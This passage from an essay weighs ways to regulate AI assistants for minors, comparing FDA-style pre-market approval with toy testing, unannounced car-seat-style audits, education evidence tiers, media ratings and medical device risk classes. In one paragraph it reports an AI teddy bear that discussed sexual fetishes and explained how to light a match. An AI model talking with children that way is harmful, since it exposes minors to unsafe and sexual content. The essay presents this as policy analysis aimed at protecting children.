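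A state can also choose what its schools buy, but that does not stop an operator from offering its assistant to anyone else. Other countries have more freedom to restrict operators. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to minors.

### The debate over an FDA for AI

The lawyer Andrew Tutt made an early case for drug-style approval in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He argued that complex algorithms, like drugs, can do harm that is hard to predict, detect and trace to a cause. He proposed a federal agency that would set standards for most algorithms and keep the riskiest off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective.

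The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, emphasised in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA's influence comes largely from its control over market entry, which makes companies produce information that would not otherwise exist. The history of pediatric trials supports this, since few companies studied children until they had something to gain by doing so or lose by not doing so.

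Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more cautious in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They see several problems with requiring approval for the most advanced AI models: the product is hard to define, nobody knows all the harms to test for, risks can spread beyond the user, and many companies may contribute to one system. They do not reject approval but recommend learning from other kinds of regulation and improving the tests first.

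These objections are weaker for an assistant aimed at minors. A regulator can define "this app, with these settings, for ages 13 to 17" more easily than a model that thousands of companies might adapt. The regulator also has a list of plausible harms. The problem of having several companies involved remains whenever an operator rents its model from a supplier.

The main objection to requiring approval is that delay also harms people. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. The Cato Institute's *AI and Health Care* argues that strict federal rules for AI would almost certainly slow innovation and lock in current ideas about childhood. Part of the reply is that some missing products are no loss. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 drug products from before 1962, it judged about 30% of them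 ineffective.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how long the results stay useful. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the homework assistant raises test scores by 0.2 standard deviations a year, and a 25% chance that it lowers them by the same amount. Immediate release brings an expected gain of 0.1 a year. If a six-month trial delays release but reliably prevents the release of a harmful assistant, the expected gain is 0.15 a year from then on, and the total gain matches that of immediate release 18 months after the trial begins. With a three-month trial, this takes nine months. A finding about giving hints instead of answers might well stay useful that long, but a measurement of a model's error rate would not.

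The other objection is that approval protects large firms, which can pay for trials far more easily than the invented assistant's operator could. Public test facilities and fees scaled to size would reduce this advantage but not remove it. Carpenter has argued elsewhere that approval can also help sellers, because buyers trust products that have passed. This might benefit a small operator that no school has heard of, if it could afford the trial.

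### Toys, car seats, school materials and ratings

Other systems for protecting minors have features that suit assistants better than drug law does.

**Toys.** A 2008 law requires an independent laboratory to test children's toys against fixed standards before sale. The tests include dropping and pulling the toys, because children predictably misuse them. Assistants need the same attention to misuse, but physical tests cannot detect a bad conversation. FoloToy withdrew an AI teddy bear called Kumma after a consumer group reported that the bear had discussed sexual fetishes and explained how to light a match. The Cato Institute sees this kind of outside testing as an alternative to federal mandates. Publicity can get a toy withdrawn, as it did with Kumma, but the consumer group found the problem only after the bear had gone on sale.

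American manufacturers certify their own child car seats, and the government then buys some and crash-tests them with dummies representing children of different ages. A regulator could similarly open ordinary accounts without warning the operator and test the assistant with a standard set of simulated minors. This would be quicker than drug approval and harder to manipulate than a test on a version prepared by the operator. However, engineers know far more about how a child's body moves in a crash than anyone knows about how adolescents respond to a chatbot.

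Federal education law ranks the evidence for teaching programmes, with well-designed experiments at the top. This approach suits the homework assistant because it measures learning and lets a school that knows its students decide. Its weakness is that the lowest category accepts programmes with only a plausible rationale and a plan to study them, so a district that relies on this category will learn little about a programme before buying it.

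**Film and game ratings.** Industry bodies rate films and video games voluntarily, so their ratings largely avoid the constitutional problem. The ratings give parents a quick description of the content instead of a single verdict on safety. But a rater can watch a whole film and can't read every conversation an assistant might have. The American ratings board for games warns buyers that it does not rate online interactions, which are almost all that an assistant offers. An assistant's label should therefore report test results and features such as memory, and should expire when the operator changes those features.

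Medical device law handles product updates better than drug law because it lets a manufacturer agree on them with the regulator in advance. It also sorts products into risk classes, so a bandage needs less evidence than a pacemaker. A regulator could similarly require less evidence for a homework tool without memory than for a companion chatbot, even if both run on the same model.
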